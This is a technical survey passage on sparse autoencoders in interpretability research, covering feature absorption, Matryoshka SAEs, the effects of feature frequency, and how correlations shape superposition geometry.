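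Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a set of eight tests for SAEs, replaced the yes-or-no count with a graded score. For each word whose letter the probe recognises, they measure how much every latent contributes along the probe's direction. If M is the main latents' contribution and A is the total positive contribution of the others, the word's score is

A / (A + M)

when M is smaller than the activation's own value along that direction, and 0 otherwise. The SAE's score is the average over words. If the main latent contributes 6, the "short" latent 3 and a few others 1 between them, while the activation's own value is 10, the score is 0.4. If the main latent is silent, it is 1.

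This score covers partial and shared absorption and works at every layer, but it omits the causal check. An average of 0.4 can mean that the main latents miss 40 percent of words entirely or that they lose 40 percent of their contribution on every word. The benchmark's settings also set no minimum contribution or similarity, so small accidental overlaps between directions add to A even where nothing has been absorbed. The score is therefore better for comparing absorption between two SAEs than for estimating how many words a latent misses.

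### Toy data came second

The first version of Chanin and colleagues' paper, from September 2024, reported the gaps in Gemma Scope and suggested the sparsity loss as their likely cause. The four-feature toy experiments came later, and absorption appeared in them only when one feature rarely or never fired without another.

The standard recipe for toy data had then been in use for two years. Tests with it could not have revealed a child feature absorbing its parent, because the data contains no parent or child features. Researchers discovered absorption in a language model because spelling happened to provide both a hierarchy and complete labels.

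The later version of the paper also includes a toy test of a BatchTopK SAE with 12 perpendicular features. One parent feature fired on 40 percent of samples, its child on 60 percent of those, and each of the other ten features on 15 percent. The SAE again absorbed the parent into the child, so absorption does not require an L1 penalty. This test isolates the effect of nesting less well than the original did. An average of 2.14 features were active, but the SAE could use only 2 latents on average, and too low an L0 is enough to mix correlated features even without nesting.

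### Matryoshka SAEs

Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, changed the training loss to protect general latents. They named their SAE after Russian nesting dolls because it contains smaller SAEs. The first m₁ latents must reconstruct the activation by themselves, the first m₂ latents must do so too, and so on up to the whole dictionary:

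L = ‖a − â(m₁)‖² + ‖a − â(m₂)‖² + … + ‖a − â(mₙ)‖²

Here â(m) is the reconstruction from a prefix, meaning the first m latents. The full loss also has a standard term that revives latents that have stopped firing. Either a penalty or a selection rule such as BatchTopK keeps the latents sparse.

The nested pair with perpendicular directions shows why this helps. The parent is present on 20 percent of inputs and the child on 5 percent, always with the parent. Suppose the first prefix contains only the parent's latent, while the full SAE also has one for the child. If the parent's latent fires whenever the parent is present, the prefix misses only the child, and its average squared error is 0.05. If the child's latent absorbs the parent, the prefix reconstructs neither feature when both are present, and its error is 0.10. Absorption therefore adds 0.05 to the error and reduces the sparsity penalty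 by 0.05λ, where λ is the penalty per active latent. It lowers the loss only if λ is above 1, whereas in an ordinary SAE any positive penalty is enough.

However, a short prefix favours hedging, as any SAE with too few latents does. The prefixes also don't discourage absorption between a parent's latent and a child's if the two always enter together, because no prefix then contains the parent's latent without the child's. Bussmann and colleagues' version, trained on Gemma-2-2b, used prefixes of 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536 latents. More than half of the latents entered only at the last step, so they had no protection against absorption among themselves.

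Bussmann and colleagues first tested the Matryoshka SAE on hierarchical toy data. They arranged features in a tree and gave each its own direction in 20 dimensions. The root was always active, and every other feature could fire only if its parent did, with a fixed probability for each parent-child link. Each activation was the sum of the active features' directions, all at the same strength. They trained an ordinary SAE and a Matryoshka SAE on 8 million samples, giving each 20 latents to match the number of features. They drew new random prefix lengths for the Matryoshka SAE at every training step.

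In the ordinary SAE, the latents for parent features stopped firing when their child features were active, while in the Matryoshka SAE they kept firing, and the learned directions matched the planted ones with only small errors. But the Matryoshka SAE's training also adjusted its sparsity to match the true average of 1.23 active features. Bussmann and colleagues list this adjustment as specific to the Matryoshka SAE, so the nested loss may not account for all of the difference.

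The data also suit the method unusually well. A parent in a tree fires at least as often as any of its children, so training a short prefix to reduce as much error as possible will tend to fill it with parents. In a language model, a common specific feature could easily take an earlier place than a rare general one from another branch. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) nevertheless extended the generator's code to test SAEs that choose their latents one after another.

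Tests on language models also favoured Matryoshka SAEs. In a small model trained on children's stories, an ordinary SAE with 300 latents had a latent for female words, including "she", "girl" and names such as "Lily" and "Sue". In an SAE with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent no longer fired on "Lily", which had its own latent. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents had both a "Lily" latent and a latent for female names that still fired on "Lily". This example matters because the hierarchy is based on meaning rather than spelling.

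The SAEs for Gemma-2-2b were trained on 500 million tokens at layer 12. The table gives results for SAEs with 65,536 latents and an L0 of 40.

| | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Explained variance | 72% | 70% |
| Training time | | About 50% longer |

Bussmann and colleagues used SAEBench's evaluations, so 0.49 is probably an average share of the letter's direction, not the share of words the latents missed. Even so, a tenfold reduction is too large to attribute to accidental overlaps. Reconstruction worsened only slightly by comparison, because absorption is one way an SAE fits more into a limited number of active latents. When the researchers fed the reconstructions back into the model, its predictions were about as good as with other SAEs at higher L0 values.

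### Absorption scores across SAE types

Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 SAEs of seven types for SAEBench, with 4,000 to 65,000 latents and L0 values from 20 to about 1,000. On Gemma-2-2b, Matryoshka SAEs had the best absorption scores and ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty had the worst. The advantage of Matryoshka SAEs was clearest at L0 values of 40 to 200. Above an L0 of 200, they were often no better than other SAEs across the benchmark. Karvonen and Nanda worked on both SAEBench and the Matryoshka paper, so the benchmark is not a fully independent check.

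Absorption worsened with width in every SAE type except Matryoshka, where it changed only slightly. Gemma Scope SAEs with 16,000 to 1 million latents followed the same trend in Gemma-2-2b and Gemma-2-9b. A higher L0 reduced absorption. These trends agree with Chanin and colleagues' results even though the two absorption scores differ in almost every detail, so the choice of thresholds is unlikely to explain them.

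Gated SAEs, which calculate separately whether a latent fires and how strongly, preserved the model's predictions better than P-annealing SAEs but consistently showed more feature absorption. Choosing between SAEs by reconstruction at a fixed L0 would therefore sometimes favor the one with more absorption.

Work on better SAEs has continued since Matryoshka training. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that nesting keeps early latents general but does not guarantee that the same useful latents will reappear in another training run or at another sparsity. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) compares SAEs built from subspaces with ordinary ones on GPT-2, and applies the absorption test to families of concepts as well as to first letters. It also reports full absorption separately, counting only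 cases where the main latents are inactive and a single other latent supplies at least 40 percent of the probe's direction. This stricter criterion guards against the accidental overlaps that SAEBench's score includes.

### Are splitting and absorption errors?

Chanin and colleagues argue that absorption makes latents unreliable as detectors. Suppose a developer wants to monitor a model with a latent that seems to track deception. Every example that activates the latent may look like deception, while some kinds of deception activate other latents instead. The developer has no list of all deceptive inputs to compare against, and so would not notice the missed cases. Absorption also makes it harder to explain a model's behaviour with a few latents, because many specific latents may have taken over parts of a general feature.

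They do not object to splitting itself, since separate latents for uppercase and lowercase L are easy to recognise and may be more useful than a single one. The forum post *looking for feature absorption automatically* distinguishes splitting from absorption by predictability. One can guess in advance how "starts with S" might split, but not which words it will miss after absorption.

Bricken and colleagues' examples support a more favourable view of splitting, that it reflects real structure at several levels. The base64 latents differed in what they predicted as well as in when they fired, so the larger SAE had found distinctions that affect the model's output. This is a good reason to accept the specific latents, but it doesn't justify a general latent that remains in the dictionary and fails to fire in a few arbitrary cases.

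Calling a latent wrong assumes that there is a right set of features to compare it with. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether SAEs find such a set, which they define as unique, complete and made up of features that can't be broken down further.

To test whether smaller SAEs were complete, the researchers added latents to them from larger SAEs. A latent carried new information if adding it reduced the reconstruction error, and duplicated information the smaller SAE already had if adding it increased the error. Latents whose direction had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with every latent in the smaller GPT-2 SAE tended to reduce the error. By that criterion, 657 of the 1,536 latents in one SAE were new compared with an SAE half its size. The others largely repeated the smaller SAE's content in a sparser form.

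Leask and colleagues tested whether latents could be broken down by training a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of a GPT-2 SAE with 49,152 latents. The meta-SAE had 2,304 latents and used about four for each direction. It broke down a latent for Albert Einstein into parts including scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy and words starting with a capital E. A language model given only descriptions of the parts picked the right latent out of five 73 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent by chance. Leask and colleagues concluded that no single SAE width gives a complete set of indivisible features and that researchers should choose a width to suit the task. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, also warns against treating an SAE's dictionary as the unique set of features.

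The evidence against completeness is stronger than the evidence against the existence of a right set of features. The meta-SAE explained only 55 percent of the variance in the latents' directions, so the Einstein latent may also contain something specific to Einstein. Its parts are consistent with absorption, since a latent whose direction combines "scientist" and "starts with E" with a component of its own looks like a child feature that has absorbed several parents. The breakdown could therefore mean that the model has indivisible features and that the SAE merged them. Leask and colleagues attribute such combinations to the sparsity penalty and are uncertain whether a right set exists.

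The two sides are also more compatible than they seem. Bussmann was a joint first author of both the meta-SAE paper and the Matryoshka paper, which treats absorption as a product of a short-sighted training objective. An SAE can keep general and specific latents side by side without either level being the correct one. Even if many dictionaries are equally valid, someone who labels a latent "starts with S" and relies on it to detect "short" will be wrong. An accurate label would be "starts with S, except for words that another latent covers", and listing those exceptions requires examining the rest of the dictionary. Absorption is therefore an error for detection, whether or not a correct set of latents exists, but not for reconstruction, because the merged dictionary loses nothing.

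### What the first-letter task can decide

The first-letter task can show that a latent does not activate on a word even though the model's activation encodes the word's first letter. With ablation, it can also show that the model uses another latent's contribution to name the letter. The task can be used to rank SAEs, but not to determine which features the model has, because the experimenter chose the category "starts with S". The model might have separate features for words starting with "sh" and "st", in which case it would be correct for an SAE to learn several narrow latents rather than one broad one.

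The search for splits only partly allows for this. A latent that covers a genuine subgroup containing 2 percent of S words would raise F1 by about 0.01, below the threshold of 0.03. The method would then treat the subgroup as missing from the main latent and could count its words as absorbed. Whether a specific latent counts as a split or an absorber therefore depends partly on how many words it covers.

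The task also counts each token in the vocabulary once, however common it is in ordinary text. Absorbing a common word lets an SAE use fewer active latents on more of its input than absorbing a rare one, and a common word is more likely to have its own latent. If common words are absorbed more often, the share of running text that a main latent misses is higher than the measured absorption rate, though nobody has reported that comparison.

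First letters also form an extreme hierarchy, with one parent above hundreds or thousands of words and few natural levels between them. "Animal" and "dog" belong to a deeper hierarchy with fewer branches at each level, where absorption could be more or less common. The "Lily" example shows that absorption happens with meanings, but not how often. First-letter features also involve only a few dozen of an SAE's tens of thousands of latents.

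Finally, the test works only if the model has learned the concept well. SAEBench's absorption scores followed substantially different patterns in Pythia-160m than in Gemma-2-2b. Karvonen and colleagues attribute this to the smaller model having learned concepts such as spelling less well, and they base their main comparisons on Gemma.

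## Equal against heavy-tailed feature frequencies

Frequency is the easiest of the three departures to study alone, because an experimenter can give features different firing probabilities and still sample each one independently. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov and colleagues trained the same SAEs on data with equal and with unequal feature frequencies.

### Recovery in the two settings

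They drew 3,200 planted directions at random in 100 dimensions to bring the ratio of features to dimensions closer to that of SAEs for language models, which often have 32 or more latents per dimension. Earlier toy tests had used about two features per dimension. In the equal setting, every feature fired with probability 0.00625. In the unequal setting, they drew each probability from a log-uniform distribution between 10⁻⁵·⁵ and 10⁻¹·², so each tenfold step in frequency contained about the same number of features. The most frequent features fired on about 6 percent of samples and the rarest on about 3 in a million.

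Both settings had about 20 active features per sample, with strengths close to 1. The SAEs had 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20, so neither the width nor the L0 was wrong. The table shows the share of features that had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with at least one latent.

| SAE type | Equal frequencies | Unequal frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK | 0.1% (3 features) | 7–9% |
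| JumpReLU | Almost none | 7–9% |
| Matryoshka | Almost none | 7–9% |

When feature frequencies were unequal, the SAEs recovered few features other than the most frequent ones. The Matryoshka SAE found a few more features of medium frequency but missed some of the most frequent ones.

These percentages count every feature equally, however rarely it fires. We could instead weight each feature by its frequency. If the TopK SAE found exactly the most frequent 43 percent, those features would account for 98.6 percent of all firings, while the most frequent 8 percent would account for about 55 percent. By this measure, unequal frequencies barely hurt TopK and helped the other three a great deal. The unweighted count is still the right one for someone looking for a particular rare feature.

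Explained variance barely reflected these differences. It was about 0.67 for the three SAEs that recovered almost nothing in the equal setting, and about 0.71 for all four in the unequal setting. With 3,200 latents in only 100 dimensions, an SAE can approximate most activations by combining wrong directions. Korznikov and colleagues found something similar in Gemma-2-2b, where a normally trained JumpReLU SAE had an explained variance of 0.85. When they forced every decoder direction to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point, explained variance was still 0.79.

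### Why SAEs miss rare features

With all strengths at 1, omitting a feature adds roughly its firing probability to the expected squared error. These probabilities sum to about 20 in both settings, so a feature's share of the possible error is its firing probability divided by 20.

A rare feature also appears less often during training, and interference makes each appearance harder to detect. With 20 other features active, the dot product of an activation with an inactive feature's direction has a standard deviation of √(20/100), or about 0.45, so it exceeds 1 on about 1.3 percent of samples. When the feature is present, the dot product exceeds 1 about half the time. The last column of the table gives the ratio of false to true readings above 1.

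| Feature | Firing frequency | Share of possible error | Appearances in 500 million samples | False readings per true one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most frequent, unequal setting | 6.3% | 0.3% | 32 million | 0.4 |
| Any, equal setting | 0.63% | 0.03% | 3.1 million | 4 |
| Median, unequal setting | 0.045% | 0.002% | 220,000 | 60 |
| Rarest, unequal setting | 0.0003% | 0.00002% | 1,600 | 8,000 |

Korznikov and colleagues trained their language-model SAEs on 500 million tokens in batches of about 4,100. At that batch size, the rarest synthetic feature would appear once every 77 batches. Even a latent already aligned with that feature would receive nearly all its training signal from samples where the feature was absent. Korznikov and colleagues don't report how long they trained the synthetic SAEs, so too little training could explain part of the failure.

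In the unequal setting, the rarer half of the 3,200 features account for only 0.7 percent of the possible error, so an SAE could omit all 1,600 of them and lose less than 0.01 in explained variance. This small loss depends heavily on the shape of the tail. The setting uses log-uniform probabilities, which fall exponentially with a feature's rank. A Zipf distribution is also called long-tailed, but its probabilities fall only as 1/rank. Under Zipf's law, the rarer half would account for about 8 percent of firings, over ten times as much.

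The SAEs had enough latents for every feature, but a spare latent can often reduce the error more by representing a common combination of features than a rare feature. The "red triangle" latent described earlier is an example. Two features that each fire on 5 percent of samples fire together on 0.25 percent, which is more than five times the median feature's frequency. Nobody has tested whether the unmatched latents in this experiment represented such pairs.

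Choi and colleagues provide evidence that a lack of examples is not the main obstacle, at least for independent features. They planted between 3,072 and 12,288 features in 768 dimensions, with an average of 60 active at once, and varied the frequency distribution from uniform to Zipfian. They trained every method for five passes over a million samples. In the hardest of the 16 settings, the rarest features probably appeared in only about 500 of those samples. The SAEs recovered less as the dictionary grew and the frequencies became more unequal, but the team's own method, ConSDL, recovered nearly all the directions and strengths in every setting.

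ConSDL searches for the sparse combination of current dictionary directions that best fits each activation, rather than computing it with an encoder. It then uses that combination to update the dictionary. It also penalises similar directions that are active on the same sample. ConSDL learned the rare features from the same samples the SAEs were trained on, so those samples must have contained enough information about these features, and the SAEs failed to use it.

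The training procedure matters even for SAEs that keep their encoder. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) tested several types of SAE on 16,384 planted features in 768 dimensions and sorted the features into five groups by frequency. Reviving inactive latents, lowering the learning rate over time and retuning the sparsity improved recovery substantially, including among rare features. The paper made these changes together, and L0 differed between the SAEs, so it is unclear which change helped most.

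Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, give a theoretical reason to expect dictionaries to recover the most frequent features first. They assume that activations are sparse sums of a fixed set of features, and that the dictionary has fewer latents than there are features. They prove that if the dictionary's sparsity matches the data and its error is within a constant factor of the lowest possible, it approximately recovers the most prevalent features, and a larger dictionary recovers more of them. The theorem also assumes that, in any pair of features, each sometimes appears without the other, although they prove an adjusted version for nested features.

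Their theory predicts that frequent features persist as SAEs get wider. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on two text-embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. About 70 percent of the features in SAEs with 4,096 latents had a match in all five larger sizes. The adjusted theorem also predicts that a parent feature lost through splitting will return in a large enough SAE. In hierarchies of word prefixes, places and species, recovery at every level was best at one of the two largest sizes, and some parent features disappeared and came back. In the first-letter results in Gemma, by contrast, absorption generally increased with width, though the models and the measures of recovery were different.

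### Whether realism only makes the task harder

Korznikov and colleagues acknowledge that their features fire independently. They argue that since three of the four SAE types fail even in this simplified test, "a more realistic setting would only increase the difficulty." They are referring to correlations, which are absent from both of their settings but present in SynthSAEBench, on which they also ran the SAEs. But making the frequencies unequal also made the test more realistic, and it made the task harder for one SAE type and easier for the other three.

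The table of false readings suggests why. In the equal setting, false readings outnumber true ones by 4 to 1 for every feature. In the unequal setting, the most frequent features fire ten times as often, and their true readings outnumber false ones. The problem is also smaller, because about 740 of the 3,200 features account for 90 percent of firings. An SAE that learns nothing in the equal setting may therefore learn the few hundred most frequent features in the unequal one. TopK already recovered every feature in the equal setting, so its recovery could only get worse.

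The reason for TopK's success in the equal setting is less clear. Korznikov and colleagues attribute it to the hard limit on active latents, which leaves training less room to find alternative solutions. That explanation does not hold for Choi and colleagues' data. With equal frequencies, their TopK SAE's score for directions was 0.98 with 3,072 features but 0.18 with 12,288, close to the roughly 0.13 that random directions would score. The ReLU SAE, which has no such limit, fell only to 0.37. Interference cannot explain TopK's drop, because with 60 active features in 768 dimensions, false readings above 1 are rare compared with true ones even for the largest dictionary.

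TopK's advantage also disappeared in Gemma-2-2b, where TopK SAEs with random, frozen parts performed competitively with a fully trained one. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that TopK's success on synthetic data was an artifact of the simplified setup. A toy test with equal frequencies can therefore rank SAE types wrongly and overstate how much they recover. BatchTopK found 3 features in the simple setting and more than 200 in the realistic one, so performance on simple data doesn't set an upper limit on performance on more realistic data.

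### Consistency between training runs

If training barely constrains the latents for rare features, two SAEs that differ only in their random initialization should learn the least similar latents for those features. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) tested this on Pythia-160m in *Position*. They trained TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents on 500 million tokens, paired the latents from two runs one to one, and measured the cosine similarity of each pair.

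| Firings per million tokens | Pairs of latents | Average similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1–2.4 | 127 | 0.51 |
| 2.4–54 | 2,542 | 0.74 |
| 54–1,200 | 10,013 | 0.84 |
| 1,200–27,000 | 3,548 | 0.89 |
| 27,000–592,000 | 33 | 0.96 |

The table uses the lower of the two latents' firing rates as the frequency, which probably exaggerates the trend. The two rates in a badly matched pair are unrelated, so taking the lower one moves the pair towards the rare end. The similarities also vary widely within each row. Still, latents in the first row fired on at most about 1,200 of the 500 million tokens, so it would be surprising if two runs learned them equally well.

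To study the cause, Song and colleagues planted 800 features in 20 dimensions and divided them into ten clusters of 80. For each sample, they chose one cluster according to Zipf's law and activated eight features from it. The TopK SAE had only 80 latents, far too few for all the features. They matched each latent to a planted feature and counted how many latents went to each cluster. If pᵢ is the probability of cluster i, the number of latents was approximately

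Dᵢ = 80 × pᵢ^β / Σⱼ pⱼ^β

where β was about 1.34. The exponent was between about 1.26 and 1.46 for all four of the Zipf distributions they tried. Because it exceeds 1, frequent clusters get more than their proportional share. The first cluster is ten times as probable as the tenth, but the formula gives it about 36 latents and the tenth fewer than 2. The learned directions also matched the planted ones better in frequent clusters.

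Song and colleagues call the ratio of latents to features in a cluster its local redundancy. Different runs can learn different latents for the same feature when this ratio is well above 1. If it is well below 1, the SAE has to leave out or blend features, and how it does so may vary between runs. Song and colleagues suggest that an SAE with too few latents overall can still have enough for its frequent clusters, but in this example even the first cluster has fewer than half as many latents as features.

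The formula is a fit to ten clusters, and each cluster's share of latents depends on how one assigns latents to clusters. The allocation was less skewed when Song and colleagues instead looked at which clusters activated each latent. The clusters also introduce dependence, since features from different clusters never fire together. In a control with equally probable clusters, the MCC with the planted directions stayed near 0.74 whether the features formed one cluster or 100, which suggests that this dependence matters little for recovery. But the control is not very sensitive, because random directions would score about two thirds with so many features in 20 dimensions.

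Consistency is attractive as a measure because it doesn't require knowing the true features. In Choi and colleagues' synthetic tests, agreement between runs correlated with recovery of the planted features, at 0.90 for directions and 0.99 for strengths. However, those features were independent. With nested features, the merged dictionary has the lowest loss, so several runs could all absorb "animal" into "dog" and agree perfectly without recovering the true features. Recovery can also be good without high consistency. When Song and colleagues gave an SAE 160 latents for 80 equally frequent features, its MCC with the planted directions was 0.95, but the MCC between runs was only 0.77.

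### Frequency and the width of the model

The frequency distribution can also affect the network that produces the activations, which has its own limited space for features. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) asked when the distribution determines how fast a model's loss falls as the model gets wider. They used Elhage and colleagues' toy network with up to 10,240 independent features. Feature i fired with probability pᵢ, at a strength drawn uniformly between 0 and 2. On average, one feature was active at a time.

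The experiments controlled superposition through weight decay, a training rule that normally shrinks a network's weights. With strong decay, only the most frequent features had a direction. Reversing the rule, so that it pushed every feature's vector towards length 1, gave nearly all features a direction.

With little superposition, a network that represents the r most frequent features perfectly and ignores the rest has the loss

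L = (4/3)(pᵣ₊₁ + pᵣ₊₂ + … + pₙ)

where 4/3 is the average squared strength. This is the same cost of omission as in an SAE. A network of width m can represent about m features without interference. If pᵢ is proportional to 1/i^α, with α above 1, the sum falls approximately as 1/m^(α−1). At α = 1.2, doubling the width reduces the loss by only 13 percent, while at α = 2 it halves it. The trained networks followed this formula closely, so in this regime the frequency distribution governs the result.

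With strong superposition, the network represents all the features, and the loss comes from interference. When many directions share m dimensions, their typical squared cosine similarity is about 1/m, so doubling the width halves the loss whatever the feature frequencies are. Liu and colleagues confirmed this for frequencies that fell exponentially, as a power law and linearly with rank, with fitted exponents of 1.01, 1.0 and 0.89 respectively.

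The frequencies start to matter again when they are very unequal. Only about m²/2 directions can stay nearly perpendicular, and the features beyond that number overlap heavily. If those features dominate the loss, it falls as 1/m^(2(α−1)). The measured exponent roughly followed

max{1, 2(α − 1)}

so the distribution had little effect until α reached about 1.5. This rule is an observation, not a derivation. A simple sum of the two kinds of error would eventually follow the one that falls more slowly, whereas the rule picks the faster one. Liu and colleagues suggest that training shifts the error between frequent and rare features, but they cannot predict where the change occurs.

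To compare this with real models, they treated each token in the vocabulary as a feature. Token frequencies had an α close to 1, and every token had a vector of substantial length, which indicates strong superposition. Under these conditions the theory predicts an exponent of 1, and they measured 0.91 ± 0.04 across four families of models with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. The agreement is good but not decisive, because wider models are usually deeper too, and they fitted a separate constant for each combination of model family and text collection.

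Equal frequencies are therefore an acceptable simplification for predicting how total loss depends on width when superposition is strong, but a poor one for predicting how well a network represents each feature. In Liu and colleagues' networks, frequent features had longer vectors and overlapped less with other features than rare ones did. An SAE trained on such activations would have to find rare features that are also harder to tell apart, a combination that randomly chosen directions don't reproduce.

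## How correlated data change the geometry of superposition

How often a feature fires affects how much space a trained network gives it, and correlations between features affect which ones share space. Most SAE tests cannot show either effect because the experimenter draws the feature directions at random, so the evidence comes from experiments in which a small network learns the directions.

### Independent features spread apart

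The toy network of Elhage and colleagues multiplies the list of feature strengths x by a matrix W, whose columns are the feature directions, and reads the strengths back with the same matrix:

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

With more features than dimensions, some directions must overlap. For n directions of length 1 in m dimensions, the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) gives n(n − m)/m as the minimum sum of squared dot products between different features, counting each pair twice. Training can't remove this overlap, but it can change which features overlap and whether their dot products are positive or negative.

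If features are sparse and independent, overlap only adds noise. Because the ReLU can remove negative interference, the loss is lowest when directions point away from one another. Elhage and colleagues compare this to the Thomson problem in chemistry, which asks how to place mutually repelling charges on a sphere. They measured what fraction of a dimension each feature gets:

Dᵢ = |wᵢ|² / Σⱼ(ŵᵢ · wⱼ)²

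Here wᵢ is the feature's column of W and ŵᵢ is the same vector scaled to length 1. A feature with a dimension to itself scores 1, and two features pointing in opposite directions score ½ each. When all features were equally frequent, the scores clustered at a few values, such as ¾ for features arranged in a tetrahedron, ⅔ for a triangle and ⅖ for a pentagon. Opposite pairs were the most persistent arrangement and appeared over a wide range of sparsity. Elhage and colleagues thought there was a good chance that these shapes were partly peculiar to their toy model.

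The shapes persist when features differ slightly in frequency. Five features that each fire on 5 percent of samples form a regular pentagon in two dimensions. When one feature becomes rarer, the others move towards it. Once it is about 2.5 times rarer than the rest, the best arrangement changes abruptly to two pairs of opposite features, and the network stops representing the rare feature.

### Features that fire together or never do

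The same paper includes less familiar experiments with dependent features. In a correlated set, a single random draw makes the features either all active or all inactive, but each active feature has its own strength. In an anti-correlated set, only one feature can be active at a time.

| Data | Dimensions | What the network learned |
|---|---|---|
| Two anti-correlated pairs | 2 | Partners point in opposite directions |
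| Two correlated pairs | 2 | Partners are at right angles |
| Three correlated pairs | 2 | Partners lie side by side in a hexagon |
| Two correlated sets of ten | 10 | Directions within each set are nearly perpendicular |

Correlated features get separate dimensions if there is room, and the unavoidable overlap falls between features from different sets. If there is no room, correlated features end up close together, and they can also merge. In the hexagon experiment, all six features kept their own directions when they fired on fewer than about 5 percent of samples. At higher frequencies, one pair after another collapsed onto a shared direction, and all three pairs had collapsed by about 25 percent. At 50 percent and above, the network did much the same as principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps only the directions along which the data vary most.

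A small calculation shows why the best arrangement reverses when features fire together. Suppose two features must share one dimension, their strengths are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and the network has no offset b. The table gives the expected squared error.

| Arrangement | One feature active | Both active |
|---|---|---|
| Second feature dropped | 0 if it is the first, 0.33 if the second | 0.33 |
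| Opposite directions | 0 | 0.33 |
| Same direction, each of length 0.71 | 0.17 | 0.08 |

Two features that rarely fire together are best represented in opposite directions. Sharing a direction is better once both fire on more than 40 percent of the samples where at least one does. Independent features reach that level only if each fires on more than 57 percent of all samples. This fits a calculation by Tom McGrath, cited in the survey, in which two equally important features can share a direction without any correlation if they fire often enough.

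### The puzzle of ordered circles

The exact angles between features in language models are clearly meaningful, but they would mean little if features overlapped only because many had to fit into a small space. The directions for the days of the week lie on a circle in calendar order, and maps of SAE latents place related latents together. Apollo Research's *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis* argued from such examples that superposition is at best an incomplete account of activation space. It acknowledged that a fuller account might also specify the correlations between features. A later reviewer replied that this concession undermines the whole argument, because the full set of correlations nearly determines the directions.

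In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) examined whether correlations could produce these arrangements. They needed exactly known features with realistic correlations, so they used words. They took the 10,000 most frequent words in WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, excluding common function words. Each sample is a list of 10,000 ones and zeros that record whether each word appears in 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs. Such a list is called a bag of words because it ignores word order and repetition.

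This gave about 1.6 million training samples and 180,000 validation samples. Every run of 20 lines counts as a sample, so neighbouring samples share 19 of their 20 lines, and the data are less varied than the same number of independent samples would be. If the split was random, most validation samples have a near-copy in the training data. That would make the validation scores a weaker test of generalisation, though it matters less for the arrangement of the directions.

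### Interference that helps

Prieto and colleagues trained Elhage and colleagues' network on these data. Its reconstruction of feature i is

x′ᵢ = ReLU(|wᵢ|²xᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ(wᵢ · wⱼ)xⱼ + bᵢ)

The first term is the signal, which depends only on the feature itself. The sum is the interference from all the other features.

Suppose two words always occur together and share one dimension, each represented by a vector of length 0.71. When both are present, each word's own signal contributes 0.5 to its reconstruction and interference from the other word contributes the remaining 0.5, so the network reconstructs both perfectly.

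The same thing can happen with many words at once. Without the ReLU, the best network projects the data onto its top m principal components. Suppose those components capture all the variation, which is the case when the covariance matrix of the features has rank m or less. The reconstruction is then exact, and the interference must equal

(1 − |wᵢ|²)xᵢ

after subtracting each feature's average. It supplies exactly the part of the feature that the signal lacks. Real text only comes close to this condition, so some interference remains harmful. A ReLU with a negative offset can remove part of it, for instance when a word's usual companions appear without the word.

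Sharing directions also requires smaller weights. Reconstructing a feature from its signal alone takes a direction of length about 1, so n features take a total squared length of about n. A projection onto m dimensions has a total squared length of exactly m, which is a tenth as much for 10,000 words and 1,000 dimensions. Weight decay penalises squared length, so it favours the projection if the data are close enough to low rank for the projection to reconstruct them well. A tight bottleneck (small m) has a similar effect because it leaves too few dimensions to represent the features separately.

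The effect of weight decay depends on the correlations between features. In Liu and colleagues' network, where features were independent, strong weight decay left only the most frequent features with a direction. When features are correlated, a network can instead shrink its weights by having features share directions.

### Twelve features on a circle

To see when a network switches from one arrangement to the other, Prieto and colleagues made artificial data with 12 features, one for each month. For each sample, they picked a point on the calendar circle and activated each feature at random, with a higher probability for features near that point. They trained networks with and without a ReLU on these data, varying the number of dimensions.

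With fewer than six dimensions, the ReLU network arranged the features much as the linear one did, following the circle in the data. With six to ten, it placed them in opposite pairs, as Elhage and colleagues' networks had done with independent features. With 12, each feature had its own dimension and the arrangement no longer followed the circle. Results were similar for data built on a figure of eight or a sphere: the two networks agreed at two and three dimensions and diverged with more.

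In two dimensions, a feature can contribute little to its own reconstruction. In an ideal projection of 12 evenly spaced months, the dot product of two months' directions is one sixth of the cosine of the angle between them, so a month's own signal has a weight of only 0.17. Each neighbouring month adds 0.14, and the opposite month subtracts 0.17. If all 12 are active, the contributions cancel.

However, these features are not sparse. With the default settings Prieto and colleagues list, about four of the 12 would be active on an average sample, so each would fire more than a third of the time. Elhage and colleagues' correlated pairs also collapsed at such high frequencies. The experiment shows that a ReLU network can use correlations in this way, but it is weak evidence about features that fire on one token in a thousand.

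Despite their different emphases, both papers find that correlated features get separate dimensions when there is room and similar directions when there isn't, but the papers differ in what the similar directions preserve. In Elhage and colleagues' paper, the paired features had independent strengths, so the difference between them varied a great deal, and merging the features lost information about that difference. In the other paper, when a few components capture most of the variation in a large group of words, the words can share those components and remain distinguishable.

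### Months, Beatles and other words

In the Wikipedia data, January appears with December and February more often than with August. PCA on the data columns for the 12 months arranges them in a circle in calendar order, and so does PCA on the directions that a ReLU network with 1,000 dimensions learned for the months. The directions for "Christmas" and "summer" point towards the months they occur with.

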